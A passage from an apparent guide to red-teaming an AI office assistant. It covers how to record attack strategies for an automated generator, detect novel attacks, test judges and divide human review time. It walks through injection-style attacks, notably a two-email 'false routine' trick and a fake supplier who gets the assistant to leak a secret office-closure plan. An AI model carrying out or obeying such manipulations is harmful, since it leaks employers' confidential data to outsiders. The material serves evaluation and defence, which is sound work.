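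A flat wage gives testers time to explore, but it also lets them put in little effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical scheme that pays contractors a wage plus a bonus and pays bounty hunters only when they succeed. It also warns that testers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. For the office assistant, a wage plus a bonus for each distinct strategy would probably work better than either payment alone.

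### From an attack to a reusable strategy

Suppose a tester gets the assistant to send the office lunch rota, a harmless stand-in for the payroll file, to an outside test address. The tester did this with two emails: the first mentioned a weekly routine that didn't exist, and the second asked the assistant to follow it. If the company saves only the second email, the generator will learn to write polite requests for lunch rotas, but not to invent a routine first.

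**The record should include the full exchange**, with both emails, the assistant's replies, the failed attempts and the version of the assistant. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to add a category, a risk level and their reasons for choosing it. Li and colleagues also kept each red-teamer's notes on how they designed the jailbreak. These notes are useful because the transcript may not show why someone changed approach. The records are dangerous if they leak, so the company needs to restrict access to them.

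It helps to record a strategy separately from the wording of the attack that used it. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated attacker that stores each strategy as a name, a short definition and an example. It derives these by comparing two attempts and having a model describe what the higher-scoring one did differently. The same method works for attacks written by people, as long as the record includes their failed attempts.

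A strategy may work only because of some feature of the target, so a record of the strategy should include the conditions under which it worked. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), most automated methods record what worked without stating those conditions. Its own method stores an explanation that later evidence can refute. Bullwinkel and colleagues' template has a similar purpose and lists the system, the person the tester is imitating, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the resulting harm.

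For the lunch rota, the finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Send an internal file to an outside address |
| Idea | One message establishes a false routine, and a later message relies on it |
| Conditions | The assistant reads earlier emails for context, doesn't check who established a routine, and can send files without approval |
| Free to vary | File, routine, language, tone, time between messages |
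| Must stay | Two messages, both from an outsider, with the request only in the later one |

A model can now write hundreds of versions of an attack prompt, in different languages and on different topics. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT can vary a seed prompt in this way. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand red-teamers' prompts into a larger set for automated tests.

**Variants should be checked to make sure they preserve the idea.** A model might put everything into one urgent email, which is a different strategy. Or it might have an employee announce the routine, but the employee may have the authority to set one, so following it might not be a failure. The filters in *WildTeaming at Scale* would miss both mistakes because they check only whether an attack has kept its harmful purpose. They are still useful, since they cut the average number of tries per success from 3.64 to 2.46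 on one small model.

The company should also test whether it has described the right idea, by sending the second email without the first. If the pair works in 14 of 40 trials and the second email alone works in 1 of 40, the false routine clearly matters. If the second email alone works in 13 of 40, the tester has found a simpler attack than they thought, and the company should rewrite the record before anyone uses it.

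### Routes into the generator

**Putting an example in the prompt** takes the least effort. The company gives the generator the definition and a sample or two, and removes them if they don't help. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red is easy to steer with a few examples or general guidance, though they base this on reading its attacks and give no measurements. AutoDAN-Turbo automates the choice of example. When the target replies, the program looks up strategies that raised the score after similar replies and adds them to the attacking model's prompt.

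**A new category in the archive** keeps a strategy from being discarded after the generator has produced it. A "false routine" column in a grid like the one in *Rainbow Teaming* would also prompt the generator to try that strategy, but wouldn't give the generator any new abilities.

**Training data** makes the change last. After training on many variants, the generator may use the strategy without a reminder and combine it with others. Training is the most expensive of these routes and the hardest to undo. If the variants are too similar, the generator could learn a phrase instead of the idea. Training is most attractive when the generator has little to start from. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters (2025)* argued that people must supply the first examples and principles in fields where no data exist.

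**A new permitted action** is the only route that widens what the generator can do. If the generator may send only one email per attempt, it can't carry out the lunch-rota attack, however many examples it sees, until the company lets it send two. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused harmful requests in the text prompt but often complied when the same instructions appeared in an image. A text-only generator couldn't have used that weakness. OpenAI gave GPT-Red access to an image generator so that it could attack through images.

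The other routes can still matter more in practice, because one good example might raise a strategy's frequency from one attempt in a million to one in ten. An example can also give the generator information it could not otherwise get, such as the assistant's use of old emails as a guide to office routine.

### Would the generator have found it anyway?

A human strategy that works hasn't necessarily added anything, because the generator might have found it the following week. The company can test this by withholding the strategy:

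1. Choose a strategy at random from those that people found and the company confirmed. Choosing one that the generator is known to have missed would bias the result.
2. Check that the generator has every action the strategy needs. If it doesn't, the answer is already known.
3. Remove the strategy and its close relatives from the generator's prompt, archive and training data.
4. Fix a budget and run the generator several times from scratch.
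5. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test look for the idea in *all* the attacks, including those that the judge marked as failures.
6. Repeat the runs with the strategy included as an example.

| Strategy withheld | Strategy supplied | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Generator finds it | Generator uses it | The human input saved some time at most |
| Generator doesn't find it | Generator uses it successfully | The human input added something at this budget |
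| Generator doesn't find it | Generator can't use it | The generator lacks a skill, or the record is poor |

The generator's budget should reflect how much it cost people to find the strategy. If a tester spent five hours on it at $100 an hour, a generator that costs $5 a run should get 100 runs. If ten testers each spent five hours and only one found the strategy, the discovery cost $5,000 and the generator should get 1,000 runs. Too few runs can make it look as if only people could have found the strategy. If the generator misses it in 10 out of 10 runs, its chance of finding it could still be as high as 26% per run, at 95% confidence. After 100 failed runs, that limit falls to about 3%.

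A published strategy is hard to remove completely because the underlying model's original training data may have included a description of it. The test is more convincing with strategies that people invented recently and haven't published. It also needs more than one strategy, because a single one might be unusually easy or hard to find.

No published study appears to have run this test, although several come close. Liu and colleagues added seven published human strategies to AutoDAN-Turbo's library, which raised its success rate against a version of GPT-4 from 88.5% to 93.4%. This resembles the test's last step and suggests the human strategies helped a little. But it doesn't show whether the program would have found those seven with more time, or whether seven more of its own would have helped as much.

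*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares attacks designed by people with attacks proposed by a model. The best human designs succeeded more often individually (63% and 60%), but adding the model's proposals improved the system's results. One of the designs counted as human, PAIR, is itself an automated method, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of software.

When comparing GPT-Red with human contestants, Wallace and colleagues deleted the human-written attack from each scenario before GPT-Red wrote its own. They didn't check whether GPT-Red had rediscovered the deleted strategies. In a separate test, they withheld whole classes of attack from GPT-5.6's training, but that measured how well a defender copes with unfamiliar attacks.

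GPT-Red and the human contestants both found attacks that imitate the target's chain of thought. This unplanned overlap is the closest thing to a positive result. If GPT-Red found the attack independently, a generator can reach at least one strong human strategy unaided, given enough training. A research team could test how typical this is by withholding the competition's 27 strategies from a generator one at a time.

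## How should people review a kind of attack not seen before?

When a tester or the generator finds a new strategy, the judge will soon be scoring attacks unlike any that people have checked it on. Its error rates on these attacks are unknown, and the success criterion may not cover what happens in them. The company should keep the scores for these attacks out of the published success rate until someone has read some of the transcripts.

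It should also store the new attacks unscored until the review, so that the generator doesn't learn from the judge's mistakes.

### Can a judge be trusted on unfamiliar attacks?

An automated judge can sometimes assess a new kind of attack reliably, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues name three changes that can make a judge less reliable: a different attack, a different target and a different subject. They tested how well the judge JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies by Llama-3.1-8B, measuring the probability that it scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. JailJudge's result ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, although another judge had already flagged these replies, so they were harder than average to classify.

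Judges did much better in other studies. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive jailbreaks in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and its judge agreed well with native speakers on whether replies were safe, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, had people label 500 replies. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, because it judged them by topic instead of content.

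The annotators in *IndicSafeEval* followed the same scoring guidelines as the judge, however, so a gap in the guidelines would have misled both.

### How a pipeline flags something new

Nobody can read every attack to see whether it is new, so a program has to pick out candidates. The methods below all flag some old strategies as new and miss some new ones that resemble old strategies.

**Distance in an embedding space.** The program turns each attack into an embedding and finds the most similar attack that people have already reviewed. If the distance between the two exceeds a threshold, it flags the new attack. The distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

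Like a diversity score, this distance reflects wording and subject as well as strategy. An old trick rewritten as a sea shanty may be far from similar attacks. Both emails in the lunch-rota attack would be close to ordinary office messages.

Length also affects the distance, so an attack can look newer just because it is short. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a generator three times with reinforcement learning and measured how alike its attacks became. Before training, pairs of short attacks on the same goal were about 0.24 to 0.26 apart on average, compared with about 0.20 to 0.21 for pairs of long ones.

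**Clustering** groups similar attacks, and the program flags any group that contains no reviewed attack. A reviewer can then read a few examples instead of hundreds of variants. But clustering may group attacks by subject instead of strategy, and a few attacks that use a new idea can end up in a large group of other attacks.

A related method compares each attack with written descriptions of known strategies. Tava used seven descriptions and labelled an attack "Other" if its similarity to all of them was below 0.25. In the samples Tava tabulated, from before training and from its first and last stages, all 6,177 successful attacks received one of the seven labels. Perhaps none was new, or the threshold may be too low to flag anything. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) uses a language model to make the comparison, and the model labels a manipulation "Novel" only if it can't reasonably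 match it to a known one. This comes closer to comparing the ideas behind attacks, but if a known category is as broad as "deception", almost any attack would match it.

**Disagreement between judges** may indicate that a case falls outside what they learned. Schwinn and colleagues define a concordance score for this:

concordance = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

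and *p* is the share of judges that call the reply harmful. Five judges who all agree score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.28 and a three-to-two split scores 0.03.

Judges also disagree about familiar attacks, particularly on difficult subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A new attack that fools all the judges in the same way produces no disagreement.

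**An action not seen before** is the most useful flag for agents. The program lists the tools, recipients and sequences of actions in reviewed runs, and flags anything not on the list. Rewording an attack doesn't avoid the flag. However, if a software update renames a tool, the program will flag every run that uses it, and it will miss an attack that uses a new argument to get an agent to send an ordinary attachment. Checking long sequences would also make nearly every long run look new, because ten tools give 100 possible ordered pairs but 10,000 sequences of four.

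### Do these flags agree with people?

There is little direct evidence on how people should review a new kind of attack. Tava collected no human strategy labels, so it's unclear how often the seven automatic labels were right. By the end of one of the three training runs, 79% of successful attacks had the same label, "hypothetical framing", while only 21% of attacks counted as near-duplicates by embedding similarity. This is consistent with attacks that repeat one idea in different words, but both figures come from the same embedding model, so they aren't independent evidence.

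Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, came closer to a proper test. They repeatedly trained a classifier to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, each time leaving out one type of jailbreak and then testing the classifier on that type. It missed 8% of jailbreaks that make an ethical appeal, the most distinctive type, and 0% to 4% of each of the other four types. Three of those four belonged to one family, so when one of them was left out, the training data still contained similar jailbreaks.

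The 8% may be too low. A program assigned most of the type labels, with accuracy somewhat above 80%, so some ethical appeals probably stayed in the training data under other labels. The classifier also had to recognise an attack, which is easier than recognising a new one.

The best figures on disagreement come from outside safety. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Because the models made many of the same mistakes, their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

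The majority vote of nine models was wrong on about 280 of 1,000 items. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Sending a reviewer the other 681 items, where the models disagreed, would therefore have caught about 90% of the majority's errors. People found a third of the items especially contentious, so a more typical set might need less review.

The company can test its own flags by adapting Hawkins and colleagues' method. People first label a library of past attacks by strategy. The company then hides one strategy at a time and checks how many attacks using that strategy the program flags as new. It also needs to count how many attacks from the remaining strategies the program flags by mistake.

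### The assistant that sent a summary

Suppose one of the 20 private files is a plan to close two offices. An outsider, posing as a supplier, emails the office assistant for an update on the company's plans. The assistant opens the file and replies that the Leeds and Cardiff offices will close in March.

The assistant attached nothing and copied no sentence from the file. The programmatic check, which looks for attachments, links and a string planted in each file, records the attack as failed. A reviewer sees the transcript only because the assistant had never before opened a private file and then written to an outsider without attaching anything.

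The reviewer starts with the threat model, because an attack outside it shouldn't affect the success rate. The threat model allows this attack because the attacker sent a single email and changed nothing else. If the attack had arrived as a calendar invitation, the reviewer would have recorded it separately and asked whether the threat model was too narrow.

Next the reviewer decides whether harm occurred, ideally before looking at the rule or the judge's verdict. The annotators in *SARSteer* didn't know which model they were judging or whether it had a defence, and the company could hide the assistant's version in the same way. The reviewer compares the reply with the file and public announcements. If the assistant had invented the closures, or the company had already announced them, nothing would have leaked. Here the closures are real and secret, so the outsider has learned something damaging.

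The reviewer turns to the criterion only after that. It counts an attack as successful if "a private file, or text copied from one, reaches an outside address", and the program applied it correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement error, where the judge departs from the definition, from a conceptual gap, where the definition itself is deficient. This case is a conceptual gap. If the company changed the program but not the criterion, it would be measuring something it had never defined.

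The strategy is old, since earlier attacks also invented a business relationship, but the region is new because the goal has changed from obtaining a file to obtaining the information in it. Any such judgement depends on what the reviewer compares the attack with. Wei and colleagues compared their 47 findings with their starting prompts, public benchmarks and known families of attack, and counted 12 as novel.

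The reviewer then has to judge severity and repeatability. OWASP stresses reproducible findings in its manual, and a single transcript can't show whether the attack works once in three tries or once in a thousand. If it works in 6 of 20 reruns, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and even 12% is enough to worry the company.

Wei and colleagues score each attack from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, then combine the scores, with severity counting for 40% and the others for 20% each. A new attack with severity 5 and novelty 10 would therefore outrank a familiar one with severity 9 and novelty 1 if their other scores were equal. The company should keep the scores separate, because novelty is a reason to investigate an attack but a poor reason to fix it first.

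Finding the cause comes last because it takes experiments. The reviewer removes the supplier story, and the assistant still sends the summary in 7 of 20 runs, so the story wasn't the cause. The assistant's standing instructions forbid sending private files but don't mention their contents, and the company's test has the same gap. When the reviewer adds "or any information from them" to the instructions, the assistant doesn't send the summary in any of 20 reruns.

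### From a new rule to a working judge

The revised criterion might count an attack as successful if "an outsider receives non-public information from a private file, in any form". It needs examples of what counts and what doesn't. Telling an outsider that two offices will close counts as a success for the attacker, while sending an employee the same summary doesn't. The company also has to decide whether merely confirming that a closure plan exists counts.

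If each file contains an invented fact, such as the name of a fictional office, a program can catch summaries that repeat it. A language model probably has to judge the rest.

That model may not apply the new rule even when it is given it. In an experiment on health conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept each reply the same and reversed the written criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of another's. Another model wrote the reversed criteria and may have made some mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain such low figures. The company should test its judge on transcripts whose verdicts the new rule should change, including this one.

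The company should record the rule, the judge model, the judge's instructions and the assistant's version with each score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that selected the top 30% of proposals by a judge's score. Changing only the judge model, from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, changed 59% of the selection. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a different judge model with the same instructions and, separately, stricter instructions for the same model. The company should also make these changes one at a time so that it knows which one changed the score.

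The attack then becomes a *regression test*, which the company reruns after every update to check that the weakness hasn't returned. The company should include other private files and wordings in the test, and keep some of them out of the assistant's training. Since the attack worked only about 30% of the time, a single run would miss an unfixed weakness about 70% of the time. All ten of ten runs would miss it about 3% of the time.

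It should also include requests the assistant ought to fulfil, such as summarising a public brochure for an outsider. Otherwise an assistant that refuses to summarise anything would pass. For cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues similarly write each topic in four ways and check that the model's caution rises with the risk.

### Rescoring earlier results

Suppose the company had tested the previous version of the assistant with 2,000 attempts and recorded 40 successes. To rescore the 1,960 failures, the company searches the logs for runs in which the assistant opened a private file and then wrote to an outsider. The search returns 150 runs, and reviewers find 50 leaks among them. They also read a random sample of the other failures, in case the assistant had learned a file's contents some other way, and find no more leaks.

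The company does the same for the current version:

| Assistant | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 90 of 2,000 (4.5%) |
| Current version | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) |

The update halved the success rate under the original rule but made no clear difference under the revised rule, where chance could easily explain the gap between 4.5% and 5.0%. Comparing 2.0% under the original rule with 5.0% under the revised rule would suggest that the assistant had become much worse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

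Rescoring still understates the problem. The generator was not rewarded for summaries in either test, so the 50 leaks from the previous version were accidental. To learn how often a deliberate attempt succeeds, the company has to run the generator again with the revised judge.

### Guarding against a convenient rule

Changing a rule after seeing the results is risky because people can choose the version that suits them. Red-teamers who are paid for each successful attack have a reason to count more attacks as successes, and a product team with a launch date has a reason to count fewer. Refusing all changes would be worse, since the company would keep counting the office-closure leak as a failed attack.

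Tava's experiment shows how to handle a similar problem openly. Tava decided in advance that a generator had lost diversity if it met two conditions: its attacks kept less than 75% of their original spread, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that line, and it still succeeded often enough. At one early check the interval reached 75.4%, so Tava recorded that the generator had not met the criterion. All three runs met it at the end. Tava later added a measure that adjusts for attack length, and by that measure none of the three intervals was entirely below 75%. Tava reported both measures and kept the original for the verdict, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

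Tava was less strict about when to stop training. It made that decision after checkpoints already looked favourable, and it acknowledges that this may make the results look more certain than they are.

For the office assistant, someone who neither ran the attack nor is responsible for the launch should approve the revised rule. That person should see the disputed transcript and some borderline examples, but not the rescored success rates. The company should calculate those only once the wording is final, and publish results under both rules for as long as it compares new versions of the assistant with old ones. A new batch of attacks, generated after the approval, gives a fairer estimate of the success rate than the transcripts that prompted the change.

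## How should a limited number of human reviews be divided across the pipeline?

The same few people have to deal with untested judges, vague rules and unfamiliar attacks, and they can read far less than a generator can produce. Help Net Security reports that one operator used Dreadnode's agent to run 674 attacks on Llama Scout in about three hours. Reading all the transcripts would take more than 22 hours at two minutes each, the median pace in *DICES Dataset*.

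### Dividing the work by stage

An hour spent on the success criterion or on new strategies affects every later attack, while an hour spent reading transcripts of individual attempts improves one estimate or confirms one finding. This difference matters more when the attacker is automated. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for automated attackers more often build the evaluation criteria into the attack loop as feedback, whereas evaluation of human attacks tends to come afterwards. If the criterion leaves out summaries of private files, the feedback won't steer the attack generator towards obtaining them.

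Reading more outputs also brings diminishing returns, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of reviews. At three minutes per review, cutting 1,000 reviews to 500 would free 25 hours and widen a margin of ±0.6 percentage points to about ±0.8. In the office-closure example, a gap in the criterion hid four of the five percentage points of the success rate. Using the 25 hours to look for such gaps seems worth the wider margin, even if most searches find nothing.

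The company still needs to read some outputs early, because a strange transcript exposed that gap. It could run a few hundred attacks, have two people read the same 50 transcripts, and rewrite the rule until they agree on what it means. It would run the other 100,000 attacks only after that. No formula gives the right number of hours for this, because nobody can calculate the value of finding a gap before knowing what it is.

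*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) divides an audit by stage more formally, using a classification developed with practitioners. Each activity is automated, augmented (a person does it with an agent's help) or reserved for people. In the paper's system for testing shopping assistants, agents suggest attacks, flag possible failures and draft reports, while people decide what counts as a failure and what to submit. In a study with 71 auditors, the average attack success rate was 14.2% with the agents and 4.0% without them. However, the auditors often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change, which probably limits the benefit of reserving those decisions for people.

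### Neyman allocation

Once the company has set aside a number of output reviews, it has to choose which outputs to read. If it wants the most precise estimate of the overall success rate, it can sort the outputs into groups and use *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934:

reviews in group *h* ∝ *N*ₕ × σₕ / √*c*ₕ, where σₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

Here *N*ₕ is the number of outputs in the group, *c*ₕ is the cost of one review and *p*ₕ is the share of outputs that are real successes. The standard deviation σₕ measures how much the correct verdicts vary within the group. It is largest when half the outputs are successes and zero when all the outputs have the same correct verdict. In that last case, one review would be enough.

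Size matters because a mistake about a large group affects more outputs. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the calculation behind the rule. With *n* reviews, a group adds *N*²σ²/*n* to the part of the estimate's variance that depends on the allocation. One more review reduces this by *N*²σ²/[*n*(*n* + 1)]. If every review costs the same, always giving the next one to the group with the largest reduction makes the variance as low as possible.

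Suppose the company has 100,000 outputs from the office assistant and can afford 1,000 reviews, all at the same cost. The judge flagged 2,200 outputs as successes, including 200 from attack regions that nobody has reviewed. It was uncertain about 5,000 and marked the rest as failures. For now, assume the company knows the success rate in each group.

| Group | Outputs (*N*) | Real successes (*p*) | σ | *N* × σ | Reviews |
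|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, known regions | 2,000 | 70% | 0.458 | 917 | 96 |
| Flagged, new regions | 200 | 40% | 0.490 | 98 | 10 |
| Uncertain | 5,000 | 20% | 0.400 | 2,000 | 209 |
| Marked as failures | 92,800 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 6,546 | 685 |

The *N* × σ column adds up to about 9,560. The outputs marked as failures account for 68.5% of that sum, so they get 685 of the 1,000 reviews. Verdicts on these outputs hardly vary, but there are so many outputs that a small error in their success rate would greatly change the estimated total number of successes.

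The groups contain 2,944 real successes in total, a rate of 2.9%. With this allocation, the estimate of that rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,000 outputs would have a margin of about ±1.0 points, and would need about 3,100 reviews to match the Neyman allocation.

*Proportional allocation* gives each group a share of reviews equal to its share of outputs. It is simple and needs no guesses about *p*. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), a jailbreak study, used it to divide 200 prompts for each type of attack among harm categories. In the office example, proportional allocation would assign 20, 2, 50 and 928 reviews, with a margin of about ±0.8 points.

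### Finding failures takes different reviews

Neyman allocation is designed for measurement and does badly at discovery. Its 1,000 reviews would find about 116 real successes, only four of them in new regions, so the company would learn roughly how often the assistant fails but very little about new ways it fails.

Reading all 200 flagged outputs from new regions would reveal about 80 real successes there. That leaves 800 reviews, which the formula divides as follows:

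| Group | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Flagged, new regions | 200 (all) |
| Flagged, known regions | 77 |
| Uncertain | 169 |
| Marked as failures | 554 |

The margin for the overall rate widens only from about ±0.59 to ±0.65 points, so the company would have good reason to accept the wider margin in exchange for 76 more confirmed successes of unfamiliar kinds.

Looking for as many successes as possible isn't the right aim either. The company could spend all 1,000 reviews on flagged outputs from known regions and confirm about 700 successes, but most would repeat weaknesses it already knows about. It would also leave 2,244 successes among the 99,000 outputs nobody had read. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with errors in language models' reasoning, gives a formula that applies here:

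success rate among unread outputs = overall success rate × (1 − share of successes found) / (1 − share of outputs read).

When reviewers find 24% of the successes by reading 1% of the outputs, the success rate among the remaining outputs falls from 2.9% to just under 2.3%. The share found and the lower rate aren't independent evidence that the reviews worked, because anyone who knows the overall rate and the number of reviews can calculate one from the other.

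The best allocation changes again if the company wants an equally precise success rate for every group. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work on estimating several scores at once, in which the largest error is minimised by allocating reviews in proportion to each group's variance, σ². The allocation then no longer depends on group size, and the 92,800 apparent failures would get only about 10 of the 1,000 reviews. This would suit a company comparing groups, but would estimate the total poorly.

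### Why read a random sample of apparent failures?

The judge marked 92,800 outputs as failures, but 464 of them are real successes. Checking the flagged outputs can't find these, so some reviews have to go to a random sample of the apparent failures.

If reviewers read 300 of them at random and find no successes, the upper limit on the share of successes is about 1%, as it is for 300 failed attacks. In a group this large, reviewers could still have missed as many as about 928 successes.

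A clean result is also fairly likely when the judge is missing hundreds of successes. At the true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 22% of the time, and a sample of 685 about 3% of the time. To be 99% sure of finding at least one, the company needs to read about 920.

Missed successes matter more as a share of all real successes than as a share of all outputs. The judge misses 16% of real successes, but these misses make up only 0.46% of all outputs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) distinguishes the two measures. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), which adjusts a threshold for human review to limit unreviewed errors, also treats the share of all decisions as the less stringent measure. A company should say which measure it is using, since "we miss fewer than 1%" could describe either.

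*TensorBound* (2026) ran such an audit while collecting reports of a particular kind of software bug. Its initial filter passed 780 reports, and people confirmed 264 of those as relevant. To find out what the filter had missed, two reviewers independently read 600 of the excluded reports, and this turned up four that belonged in the collection.

Four in 600 is 0.67%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.5%. If the office assistant's apparent failures gave the same result, the company would estimate about 620 missed successes and couldn't rule out 1,400. The audit would still be worth doing, because the company would at least know that its judge was missing successes.

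### Pilot samples when the rates are unknown

Companies don't know *p* for each group in advance and usually have to estimate it from a small pilot sample. *Bayesian Optimal Sample Design for Surveys with Heteroscedasticity* (2026) simulates surveys with five groups and draws 15 pilot observations from each. It describes equal numbers as reasonable when there is no prior reason to favour one group.

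A small pilot can badly misallocate reviews when successes are rare. Suppose the company reads 50 outputs from each of its four groups. There is a 78% chance that the 50 apparent failures include no real success. The estimated *p* is then zero, so σ is also zero, and the formula assigns no further reviews to the group that should have received most of them.

The resulting estimate would include no successes from the 92,800 apparent failures. It would put the overall rate at about 2.5%, with a calculated margin of only ±0.2 points, so the true rate of 2.9% would fall outside that range.

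Morikawa and colleagues measured how much error this can cause in a simulation of five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. A rule that always allocated reviews using its current estimates of σ had a mean squared error between 5 and 79 times that of an allocation based on the true values. Giving every group the same number of reviews led to an error at most 1.5 times that of the true-value allocation.

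The paper's own method, TS-Neyman, keeps a range of plausible values of σ for each group. Before each review, it draws one value at random from each range and picks the group where another review would help most if those values were correct. A group with few reviews has a wide range, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high, and the group then gets another review. In the same simulation, the squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

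A simpler remedy may be enough for the office assistant. When estimating *p* for the allocation, the company can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group's pilot results. With no successes in 50 apparent failures, this gives an estimate of 1 in 52, or 1.9%. That is nearly four times the true rate, so the group gets somewhat too many reviews, but this does much less harm than an estimate of zero. The final margin is still only about ±0.6 points.

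Setting a minimum number of reviews for each group also helps. Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimums for another reason, which is that optimising one average can leave few reviews for small groups that matter for safety. The ten reviews that Neyman allocation gives to new attack regions are an example.

### Choosing uncertain or severe cases

Reviewers often want to start with the outputs that look most uncertain or most serious, which is sensible, but successes will then make up a larger share of the reviewed outputs than of the whole set. The 1,000 reviews under Neyman allocation contain about 116 successes, so a plain average would give a success rate of 11.6%, four times the true rate.

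The company can remove this bias by weighting each reviewed output by one divided by its chance of selection. Reviewers read 96 of the 2,000 flagged outputs from known regions, so each stands for about 21. They read 685 of the 92,800 apparent failures, so each stands for about 135. With these weights, the estimate returns to 2.9% on average.

Severe cases fit into the same scheme. If the company reads every output in which the assistant opened the payroll file, those outputs form their own group, with a selection chance of 1 and a weight of 1, and random sampling continues among the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for checking whether people still understand AI-produced research. Auditors choose some work because it is important, novel or risky, and some at random to track trends.

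The chance of selection can also differ for each output. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, extend prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's average with a sample of human labels. If a person reads an output, its contribution to the total is:

judge's score + (human verdict − judge's score) / chance of review.

An output that nobody reads adds only the judge's score to the total. Suppose the judge gives an output a 10% chance of being a leak, the output has a 5% chance of review, and a reviewer finds that it is a leak. It then adds 0.1 + 0.9/0.05, or 18.1, to the total. One leak counts for this much because it makes up for the 95% of similar leaks that nobody reads. The method fails if any output has no chance of review, because no weight can make up for outputs that people never see.

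Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an output's chance of human review should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and that people should always read the outputs with the highest expected error. They also calculate what share of outputs people should read if every output has the same chance of review. Suppose a human review costs $2, an automated verdict costs one cent, and the true attack success rate is 4.9%. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, people should read about 5% of outputs. If the false positive rate is 8% instead, under the same rule, it is better to use human reviews alone.

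Large weights make the estimate sensitive to a few labels. If reviewers find five successes among the 685 apparent failures instead of three, the estimated total rises by about 270. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with rarer failures, down to a few in 100,000. Its reweighted estimates mostly came close to direct counts. But where the sample covered the relevant failures poorly, some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because a single rare failure accounted for the whole estimate. Plain random sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures at all.

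Grouping outputs may be safer than giving each its own weight. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used individual weights successfully on text classification. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted that method to models that write longer answers and found that it did no better than random sampling. They attribute this to questions on which the smaller model used to predict difficulty was confident but the model being tested was not. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were received very large weights. The estimates improved when they sorted the questions into five groups and gave every question in a group the same chance of selection.

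### Second readings and specialist time

A second reading of an output can catch a reviewer's mistake, but it uses time that could go to another output. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its simulations of comparisons between two models, with the total number of ratings fixed, results could be more reproducible when each item received as many as 100 ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters per item, from 40 to 100 for one measure on the DICES safety conversations.

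These results may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks and different sources of disagreement. Collecting many ratings per item makes sense when the company wants to know how opinion divides on an offensive joke. For a payroll leak, reviewers mostly agree on what counts, so reviewing more transcripts once each will usually give a more precise estimate of the success rate.

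The exception is a success found among the apparent failures, because each one adds 135 to the estimate. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 1% of failures successes. In the sample of 685, they would record about seven false successes alongside three or four real ones. The false ones would add more than 900 to an estimate that should be 464. Rereading every success in this sample would take only about ten more reviews and remove most of the error. Rereading a random tenth of the other outputs would show how often reviewers make mistakes elsewhere.

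Berrada and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested one large model on a set of film-review sentences. Their method did poorly, and they traced the failure to the many incorrect labels in the set. Choosing outputs that look hard to judge may also mean choosing the ones people are most likely to misjudge.

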